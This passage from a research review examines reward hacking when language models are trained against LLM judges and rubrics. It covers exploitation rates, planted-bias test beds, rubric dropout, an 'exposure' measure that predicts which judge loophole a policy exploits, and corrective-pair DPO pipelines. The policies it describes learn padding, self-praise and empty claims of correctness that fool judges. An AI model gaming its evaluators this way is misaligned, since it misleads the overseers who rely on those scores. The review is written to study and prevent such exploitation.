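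The judges that copied the reference judge's reasoning probably reproduced the reference judge so closely, weaknesses included, that text which misled one also misled the other. Their results therefore don't show that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. This explanation is supported by the judges that learned to reason without such copying, because policies trained against them also learned to exploit them, but the reference judge detected it.

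So the reference judge in a corrective pipeline should not be the model that labelled the training judge's data. Complete separation isn't enough, since GPT-4.1 had no such connection and was still misled. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be more resistant, but anyone who read a few of these responses would have seen the problem immediately.

### Judges that misapply a rubric

A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes in applying the rubric or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same responses against the same rubrics.

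Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

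The rise is more informative than the level, because a judge that makes random errors will mark some criteria as newly met even if the policy hasn't changed. Such errors probably explain part of the high starting figures. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

The weak judge's errors also hurt scores on an outside test, HealthBench. The medical policy trained against the weak judge peaked after 200 steps and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained against the strong judge stayed near its best score to the end.

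Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response had left unsaid, and in 29% it matched the response to the criterion too loosely. For example, a capsule reply that says "timing matters with antibiotics" might get credit for explaining that the next dose is too close.

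### Rubrics that leave things out

Better judging doesn't help if the rubric omits important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its responses with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

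| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The trained policy's responses were 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. It met 42.5% of the criteria that required including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those that required being accurate or leaving something out, down from 51.6%.

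The judges' instructions may partly explain the size of the reversal. The judges without a rubric still rated conciseness and relevance, and their prompt told them to score a long response with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes longer responses more likely to score lower. No doctors compared the two sets of responses. Even so, the drop in factual correctness is worrying for corrective pairs, because revising from a list of unmet criteria also encourages adding material.

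The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without calling the panel. They give the policy the rubric and have it write responses, then measure how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in the prompt:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

A gap near zero means the policy writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judges' scores kept rising almost to the end, so they did not show that the panel's score had peaked.

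### Which biases a policy finds quickly

In real training, many biases act at once, and nobody knows a response's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test bed, CHERRL, with biases they had planted themselves. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second checked for a particular feature. The training reward was

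reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the response has the planted feature.

The features were certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of detailed instructions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn it in the time available.

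The step at which exploitation began varied greatly. It came earlier when the feature was more common in good responses at the start of training. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the feature in successful responses divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones, over the first 60 steps:

| Dataset and planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
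| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Training also reinforces features that accompany good work. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the order is the same in both datasets. If this order holds more widely, length and extra explanation may be among the first biases a policy exploits, because many good corrections add an explanation.

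Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Exploitation also reduced what the policies learned. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bias towards blessings, the score reached only 43.2, and with a bias towards self-praise it fell to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard often barely changed, and the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the planted preferences. A general benchmark with an LLM judge may therefore miss the damage.

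The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could find the starting point from training logs alone, without being told which bias they had planted. Their best agent missed none of the six cases and was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read the responses from each step separately missed three. A developer checking for drift should therefore compare new responses with old ones side by side.

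### Rubric dropout

If a policy exploits a rubric because the criteria never change, one remedy is to vary them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the responses in a group were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

Suppose one capsule reply leads its group by 4 points because it satisfies a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by 4 because it satisfies four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both replies lead by 2 points on average. But the first reply's lead is always either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1. In general, for a dropout rate f, the variance is

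f(1 − f) × Σ (weight × lead on that criterion)².

Dropout therefore makes the reward vary more for a response that depends on one criterion than for one that is better in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge on two other benchmarks. The table shows each policy's best score from the reference judge at any point in training, and its average between steps 400 and 600:

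| Policy and dropout rate | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 8B, about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 8B, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, none | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 4B, about 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| 4B, about 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

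Dropout mainly slows the decline in scores. It raises the late scores by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA, but hardly changes the best scores. After its peak on ResearchQA, the 8B policy fell by 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with the 50% rate.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The 8B policy without dropout scored 31.2 at its best checkpoint on HealthBench-Hard, above the 30.1 that dropout preserved, and on ResearchQA the difference was about ten points. Picking the best of 30 checkpoints slightly inflates a policy's score, but not by that much. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford a reference judge to show when to stop.

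Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best, and 60% did slightly worse than no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria that the policy was already exploiting.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together raises this to 50%. This change improved the results further for every model size. Yang and colleagues generally ran each setting once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

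### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge may have many flaws, and a developer has to decide which to fix first. The obvious choice is the one that misleads the judge most often. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that this is often wrong, because a policy can only learn to exploit a flaw by producing responses that trigger it. They define a pattern's exposure as

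exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on such responses. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern should earn per step at the start.

With 256 responses per step, as in their experiments, three invented patterns might compare as follows:

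| Pattern | Share of responses | Wrongly accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 10% | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2% | 70% | 2.2 |
| C | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

The policy produces A most often, and the judge is most likely to accept C, but B earns the most rewards, so the policy will probably exploit B first.

The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy. The judges compared each answer with the correct one, yet some judges accepted answers with no mathematical content, such as a bare claim to be right. The policy almost never wrote such answers by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 responses fitting any of the 14 patterns under study, so the researchers added the patterns to its training examples at different rates before starting GRPO.

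The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified this pattern in six runs, and the policy's own tendency alone in two. In five runs, the exploited pattern ranked first on neither measure. The policy exploited patterns with higher exposure earlier, after a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/exposure. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became dominant within the 300 training steps.

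Those added examples made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs, far more than a developer would expect to find. But in six other runs with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, exposure again predicted the right one every time. The researchers had recorded these predictions before training. In four more runs they blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of the four.

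A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how safe it is to train against. In one comparison, a judge trained to check answers was 97.9% accurate, and the model it came from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the trained judge in all three runs and the original model in only one, because the trained judge was more likely to accept the patterns that the policies produced.

Exposure doesn't predict what happens later. In several runs, a second pattern replaced the first because the judge accepted it even more often, so a developer who fixes only the first flaw may only delay the problem. In two runs where the researchers blocked the pattern that had originally won, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

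All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which GRPO's formula helps to explain. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted one has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on the hard problems, for an advantage of about 1.9, and about 64% on the easy ones, for an advantage of 0.7. An undeserved reward therefore counts for much more on hard problems, where the policy has few legitimate ways to earn one.

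These results come from one small policy, known patterns, and problems that have correct answers. An essay can mislead a judge in ways that no list of patterns includes, and it is much harder to measure how often a judge wrongly accepts a slightly overstated argument than how often it accepts an empty answer.

### From GRPO to rounds of DPO

The experiments with reasoning judges, rubrics, planted biases and exposure all used GRPO. Training on corrective pairs with DPO differs in ways that could slow exploitation, but exploitation is still possible. In the experiment described earlier, where a model judged its own answers to mathematics problems, repeated DPO filled its output with convincing errors.

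The clearest difference is how often the judge scores new responses. Liu and colleagues' policies received new scores at every step for up to 1,200 steps, and their misleading strategy began to spread rapidly only after 700 or more. PACE has four rounds, so a strategy that the policy rarely produces has far fewer chances to spread, although each round of DPO can change the policy substantially. Common features such as length are a more immediate risk than elaborate deception.

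In GRPO, the policy's own responses earn the rewards. In a corrective pair, the reviser writes the chosen response, so the exposure depends on the reviser's habits. Suppose that in 1,000 corrections, a reviser pads 300 without improving them and invents a source in 10. If the judge accepts 20% of the padded corrections and 90% of those with invented sources, the training set will contain 60 padded corrections and 9 with invented sources. Padding is then the more urgent problem, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it. If the policy revises its own drafts, it will pad more in the next round, and the exposure will grow as it does in GRPO. A fixed outside reviser's habits don't change as the policy trains, which removes this source of growth.

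When a draft misleads the judge into overrating it, the judge may find nothing to correct or may reject a good correction. Either way, no corrective pair enters the training set. The pipeline doesn't directly reward the draft's fault, but the policy never learns to avoid it.

The effect of hard prompts doesn't carry over to DPO in the same form, because DPO doesn't divide rewards by the spread within a group, and every pair starts with the same weight. Hard prompts are still risky because false positives make up a larger share of the accepted corrections, as they do with PACE's hardest problems. Rubric dropout could carry over more directly if the judge compared each draft and correction on a random half of the criteria, which would sometimes reverse the label on pairs that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

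Developers can also update the judge between rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds of reinforcement learning with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a large reward model that stood in for people labelled new responses from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a small reward model on those labels. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed with each round but never closed, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training the small model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest.

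Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had begun to exploit the reward model. Restarting has a drawback for corrective pairs, because the rejected drafts come from a later policy and may contain mistakes that the original wouldn't make. The developer would have to choose between using pairs that match the policy and starting from a policy that hasn't learned to exploit the reward model.

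The new labels in this experiment always came from the model that defined good performance. Retraining on the verdicts of a biased LLM judge would not remove the judge's biases. Removing them would take new labels from people, or from a judge that doesn't share those biases.

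## Pipelines tested on open-ended tasks

No published system seems to combine every step of the proposed pipeline, but six cover large parts of it. Two train entirely on corrective pairs. *SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) has a policy improve its own responses to general instructions. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces AVES-DPO, in which a model corrects its own descriptions of images.

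Three other pipelines mix correction with selection. *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents EVOLVE, in which the policy revises each draft three times and a reward model picks a pair from the four versions. *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) selects the best of several passages for a long text and rewrites only the weak ones. In *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the policy responds again after a real user complains, but the rejected response is the ChatGPT reply the user disliked, not the policy's own draft.

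*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no corrections. Its policy only ranks its own samples, so the paper is a useful example of what selection can do alone.

| System | Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the label | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPO | Policy's revision | Policy's draft | Nothing: the revision always wins | Reference responses, example revisions by GPT-4 Turbo |
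| AVES-DPO | Policy's revision | Policy's draft | Detectors and larger vision models find no error in the revision | Their list of errors in the draft |
| EVOLVE | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version | A reward model | Its scores, existing preference data |
| LongDPO | Best passage, rewritten if weak | Another passage | Llama-3.1-70B | Its scores and critiques |
| DRIFT | Policy's response after a complaint | ChatGPT's reply | The complaint, as identified by GPT-4 | The complaint |
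| SERL | Samples that win more comparisons | Samples that win fewer | The policy itself | None |

SERL uses GRPO, so its last two kinds of response are rewarded or penalized samples, not fixed pairs. All six systems beat the methods in the next table. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| System and policy | Measure | Before | Comparison method | System |
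|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPO, Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 5.8% | 9.2% (DPO on existing pairs) | 25.2% |
| AVES-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions with a false object (lower is better) | 51.4% | 38.4% (DPO on GPT-4V's corrections) | 12.2% |
| EVOLVE, Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled, no revision | 15.9% | 34.1% (rounds of DPO) | 45.0% |
| LongDPO, LongWriter-Llama-8B | Quality score from GPT-4o | 85.1 | 85.7 (DPO on selected pairs) | 88.3 |
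| DRIFT, Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench, a set of hard questions from real users | 48.7 | 48.9 (rounds of DPO) | 51.1 |
| SERL, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 52.4% | 54.7% (Meta-Rewarding, an earlier self-judging method) | 59.9% |

### How the systems write and check corrections

For SGPO, Lee and colleagues first had GPT-4 Turbo revise the policy's drafts. Given a prompt, a draft and a reference response, it wrote a version that stayed close to the draft and was no better than the reference. They then trained the policy to produce such revisions from the prompt and draft alone. Next, the policy drafted and revised responses to about 60,000 other prompts, this time with a reference response provided. Lee and colleagues used these pairs for DPO, treating every revision as the better response.

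The paper's examples show why a check would be useful. One draft claims that plastic debris can "ingest wildlife". The revision fixes this but is about 50% longer, although the user asked for only two concerns about ocean pollution. In another example, the user sets a limit of 200 words for all future answers, and the revision opens by repeating this instruction word for word.

AVES-DPO has a much stricter check. It breaks the policy's description of an image into objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. Two object detectors look for each object, and two larger vision-language models resolve the detectors' disagreements and check the rest. An element counts as false only if both checkers reject it. The policy removes or replaces the false elements and adds missing details. The pipeline then repeats the check, and discards descriptions that still fail after three attempts,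 or five for the larger policy. This works because most of the facts can be checked against the image, as they can against the leaflet in the capsule example.

EVOLVE also has to teach the policy to revise, because ordinary models revised badly. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revised its responses three times with one prompt, their average score from a reward model fell from 7.77 to 5.47. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained their policy to turn the rejected response in existing pairs into the chosen one. Having the policy evaluate its draft before revising gave smaller gains than revising directly, which they attribute to its poor self-evaluation.

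LongDPO gets its critiques from a larger model instead. The policy writes a long text in up to four stages, with four candidate passages at each. Llama-3.1-70B scores the passages on seven principles and checks them against facts stored from earlier stages. If the best passage scores 2.5 or less out of 5, the larger model explains what another passage did better, and the policy writes a new passage using up to three of its suggestions.

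DRIFT relies on users' complaints to identify faulty replies. Wang and colleagues started from a dataset of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 had identified dissatisfied users in 12% of them and satisfied users in only 5%. The policy receives the whole conversation, including the failed reply and the complaint, with an instruction to improve. No model or person checks whether the new response would satisfy the user.

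### What correction adds

The most relevant experiment is an ablation of EVOLVE in which Zeng and colleagues replaced the chain of revisions with independent samples but still labelled the pairs with the reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, training on revisions gave length-controlled win rates 2.9 to 9.2 points higher than training on independent samples, depending on the training round and on whether the policy could revise its answers during the test. On Arena-Hard, the advantage was only 0.7 to 2.1 points.

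This supports correction over selection, but the policy had already learned to revise, and its training loss included a term for revising one response of a pair into the other. Both may favour data made by revision, so an ordinary policy trained with plain DPO might gain less.

Another EVOLVE experiment shows the value of checking revisions with a reward model. A simpler version always used the first draft as the rejected response and the third revision as the chosen one. After two rounds, this version's direct answers reached 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 19.1%. With pairs selected by the reward model, they reached 45.0%. The reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 68% of the simpler version's pairs in the first round and 63% in the second, so its scores did not support about a third of the labels. Reward-model selection may also help by picking responses that differ more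 in quality.

LongDPO's ablation separates self-criticism from outside criticism. All three versions in the table used the same search for good passages, and the figures are GPT-4o's average quality scores:

| Method | LongWriter-Llama | LongWriter-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Rewriting with the policy's own critiques | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Rewriting with Llama-3.1-70B's critiques | 88.2 | 88.4 |

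Rewriting helped even without outside critiques, and the larger model's critiques added another 1.2 or 1.3 points. Rewriting uses more computation than selection alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The rejected passage is a different sample from the one the policy rewrote, so the experiment doesn't test the close contrast of a corrective pair.

SGPO's ablation changes the chosen response but keeps the rejected draft the same. With Llama-3-8B, using the policy's revision gave a length-controlled win rate of 20.6%, compared with 15.0% for the reference response. But much of SGPO's overall gain probably comes from something other than corrective pairs. The policy learns to revise by imitating GPT-4 Turbo's text, which could improve its ordinary responses before DPO begins. Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.2% with the full method, but only 6.6% or 11.6% when it received just the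 pairs from a separate model trained to revise, depending on that model's training data. Lee and colleagues conclude that revisions work best when they come from the policy itself. Testing the policy after imitation but before DPO would show how much of the gain is due to imitation.

AVES-DPO's comparison has a similar problem. The policy's own corrections reduced false objects far more than GPT-4V's did, and Lim and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4V's unfamiliar style. The policy assigned much lower probabilities to GPT-4V's corrections, which is a known difficulty for DPO. But the policy also had a list of the draft's errors, and its work was checked repeatedly. The paper doesn't describe GPT-4V as having either advantage, and 29% of GPT-4V's own descriptions contained a false object. The checking may explain more of the result than the choice of reviser.

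DRIFT and its main baseline differ only in the rejected response. In both, the policy writes the chosen response after reading a complaint about ChatGPT's reply. DRIFT rejects that reply, while the baseline rejects the response the policy wrote before reading the complaint, so the baseline's pairs are closer to corrective pairs. With about 4,000 pairs each, DRIFT scored higher on WildBench at both policy sizes. This is mild evidence against always rejecting the policy's own draft, although the complaint may not apply to that draft.

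These experiments all favour adding some form of correction, but none compares corrective and selected pairs with everything else equal. CLAIR comes closer, and in its experiments the better type of pair depended on the training objective.

### Shared errors between training and evaluation judges

An evaluation judge can't reveal a training judge's mistake if it makes the same one. If both overrate long responses, a policy that has learned to write longer but slightly worse responses will look like an improvement.

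SGPO is the most exposed to this problem. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the example revisions and checked that they improved on the drafts. It also judged the responses on both final benchmarks and wrote the responses that the policy was compared with on AlpacaEval 2.0. A policy that had only learned GPT-4 Turbo's style would probably do well on this evaluation. The DPO baseline shared part of this advantage because GPT-4 had scored its training pairs, but it did not imitate revisions by GPT-4 Turbo.

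The other systems separate labelling from evaluation better. In EVOLVE, an open reward model labels the policy's revisions, although the earlier preference training used pairs scored by GPT-4, which is related to the benchmark's judge. LongDPO uses a Llama model for training and GPT-4o for evaluation. AVES-DPO has the most independent test, because it counts false objects by comparing descriptions with annotated images, without an LLM judge.

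SERL's policy judges its own samples during training, and GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo evaluates the result. The policy also earns a reward for consistency between its verdicts on pairs and its overall ranking. A judge with a stable bias could earn this reward too, so Ou and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted only comparisons between responses of similar length. Without the order swap, the judge came to favour the second response, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 dropped from 59.9% to 54.0%. Without the length restriction, summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few steps instead of staying near 600.

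GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo judged the summaries similarly, which Ou and colleagues take as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. This evidence is weak because both judges come from OpenAI and could share biases. Even a judge not used in training can be misled in the same way, as the inflated Arena-Hard score showed.

### Where the measures disagree

Several papers report one measure that improves greatly and another that barely improves or gets worse:

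| Change | Measure that improved | Measure that did not keep up |
|---|---|---|
| EVOLVE: three revisions per answer | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled: 45.0% to 62.3% | Accuracy on MATH: 48.7% to 50.1% |
| SGPO: a second round, Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted: 29.6% to 34.2% | Length-controlled: 25.2% to 23.6% |
| DRIFT: two rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted: 37.7% to 40.5% | Length-controlled: 39.7% to 37.1% |
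| AVES-DPO: 13B policy | Descriptions with a false object: 50.4% to 11.3% | Hallucination rate according to GPT-4: 54% to 58% |

EVOLVE's headline score of 62.3% depends on those three revisions. Zeng and colleagues use it to place their 8-billion-parameter policy above GPT-4o, but without revision the policy scores 45.0%, below the 57.5% that Ou and colleagues report for GPT-4o. The revisions also improved mathematics much less than judged quality. ScoRe, a reinforcement learning method for self-correction, matched EVOLVE's 50.1% on MATH when both could revise, although it trailed by 26.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0.

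EVOLVE learned more than how to please judges, because it also improved on MATH, where answers can be checked against known solutions. Two rounds of training raised the accuracy of its direct answers from 38.3% to 48.7%, while the DPO baseline improved only from 35.1% to 36.7%. Revising at test time added little.

Longer responses most likely explain the SGPO and DRIFT results. DRIFT's results are also less consistent than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their 14-billion-parameter baseline, trained on a similar amount of data, reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.3%, above DRIFT's best of 45.4%. For the smaller policy, a preliminary stage with 491 pairs raised the length-controlled rate from 39.7% to 42.1%, which was most of the gain, and the full DRIFT training reached 42.7%.

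AVES-DPO shows that a factual check can also mislead, because counting errors but not omissions rewards a policy for writing less. The 13-billion-parameter policy made fewer false claims about objects, but it mentioned only 40% of the objects it should have covered, down from 51%. Its score on MME, a general test of visual ability, fell from 1,528 to 1,364, with a particularly large loss in reading text. Lim and colleagues suggest that this policy became too cautious. The smaller policy's coverage fell by a similar amount, but its MME score rose and GPT-4 found fewer hallucinations.

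LongDPO's measures conflict less. Besides the higher scores from GPT-4o, LongWriter-Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 57.7% to 61.3%. Ping and colleagues also tested whether LongWriter-Qwen could recognize claims that a source supports. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.7%, but fell to 72.3% when they collected the data without the stored facts. This test measures how well the model checks claims, not whether its own long texts are true.

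Three people also compared LongDPO's texts with those of the untrained models. They preferred LongDPO's for diversity in 65% of cases and for consistency and informativeness in 62% each, and preferred the untrained models' in 22% to 32%. The annotators agreed only 58% to 65% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 12 points. These ratings support LongDPO as a whole, but they can't show whether correction helped, because nobody compared its texts with those of a policy trained on selected pairs.

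### A comparison that would test the proposal

A decisive experiment would train the same policy on four sets of pairs, built from the same prompts. The judge would also be the same wherever a set needs one:

| Training set | Chosen response | Rejected response | What a comparison with corrective pairs would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective pairs | Revision that the judge prefers to the draft | Policy's draft | |
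| Selected pairs | Best of several samples | Worst of those samples | Whether correction beats selection |
| Independent responses | Reviser's response, written without the draft | Policy's draft | Whether working from the draft helps |
| Unchecked corrections | Every revision | Policy's draft | Whether the judge's filter helps |

The revision and selection sets should cost the same to produce. If a response takes 500 tokens and a critique takes 200, a draft, critique and revision take 1,200 tokens. If the judge accepts 60% of revisions, each accepted pair takes an average of 2,000 tokens, enough for four samples. A fair comparison would therefore give selection four samples per prompt, not two. The budget also has to include the judge's calls and any difference in price between the policy and a stronger reviser. Equal budgets may produce unequal numbers of pairs, so a second experiment should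 fix the number of pairs instead.

Researchers would need to train on every set with at least two objectives, such as DPO and APO-zero, and report all the results. Several training runs per set would show how much scores vary by chance. Researchers should use prompts outside the test to decide when to stop training.

People would then compare the policies' responses to new prompts without knowing which training set each policy was trained on. The responses should appear in random order, and prompts about medicine or law need raters with relevant expertise. If people truly prefer one policy's responses 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. A 60% preference needs about 200. Reporting the results separately for responses of similar length would show whether one policy wins mainly by writing more.

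Some prompts should include a source, such as the capsule leaflet, so that raters can count false statements and important omissions. Tests with known answers would show whether training had damaged other abilities.

A reference judge should assess the same pairs of responses as the human raters. If people were evenly divided between the corrective and selected policies but the judge preferred the corrective policy 60% of the time, the result would show that the judge is biased towards corrected text, not that the writing improved.
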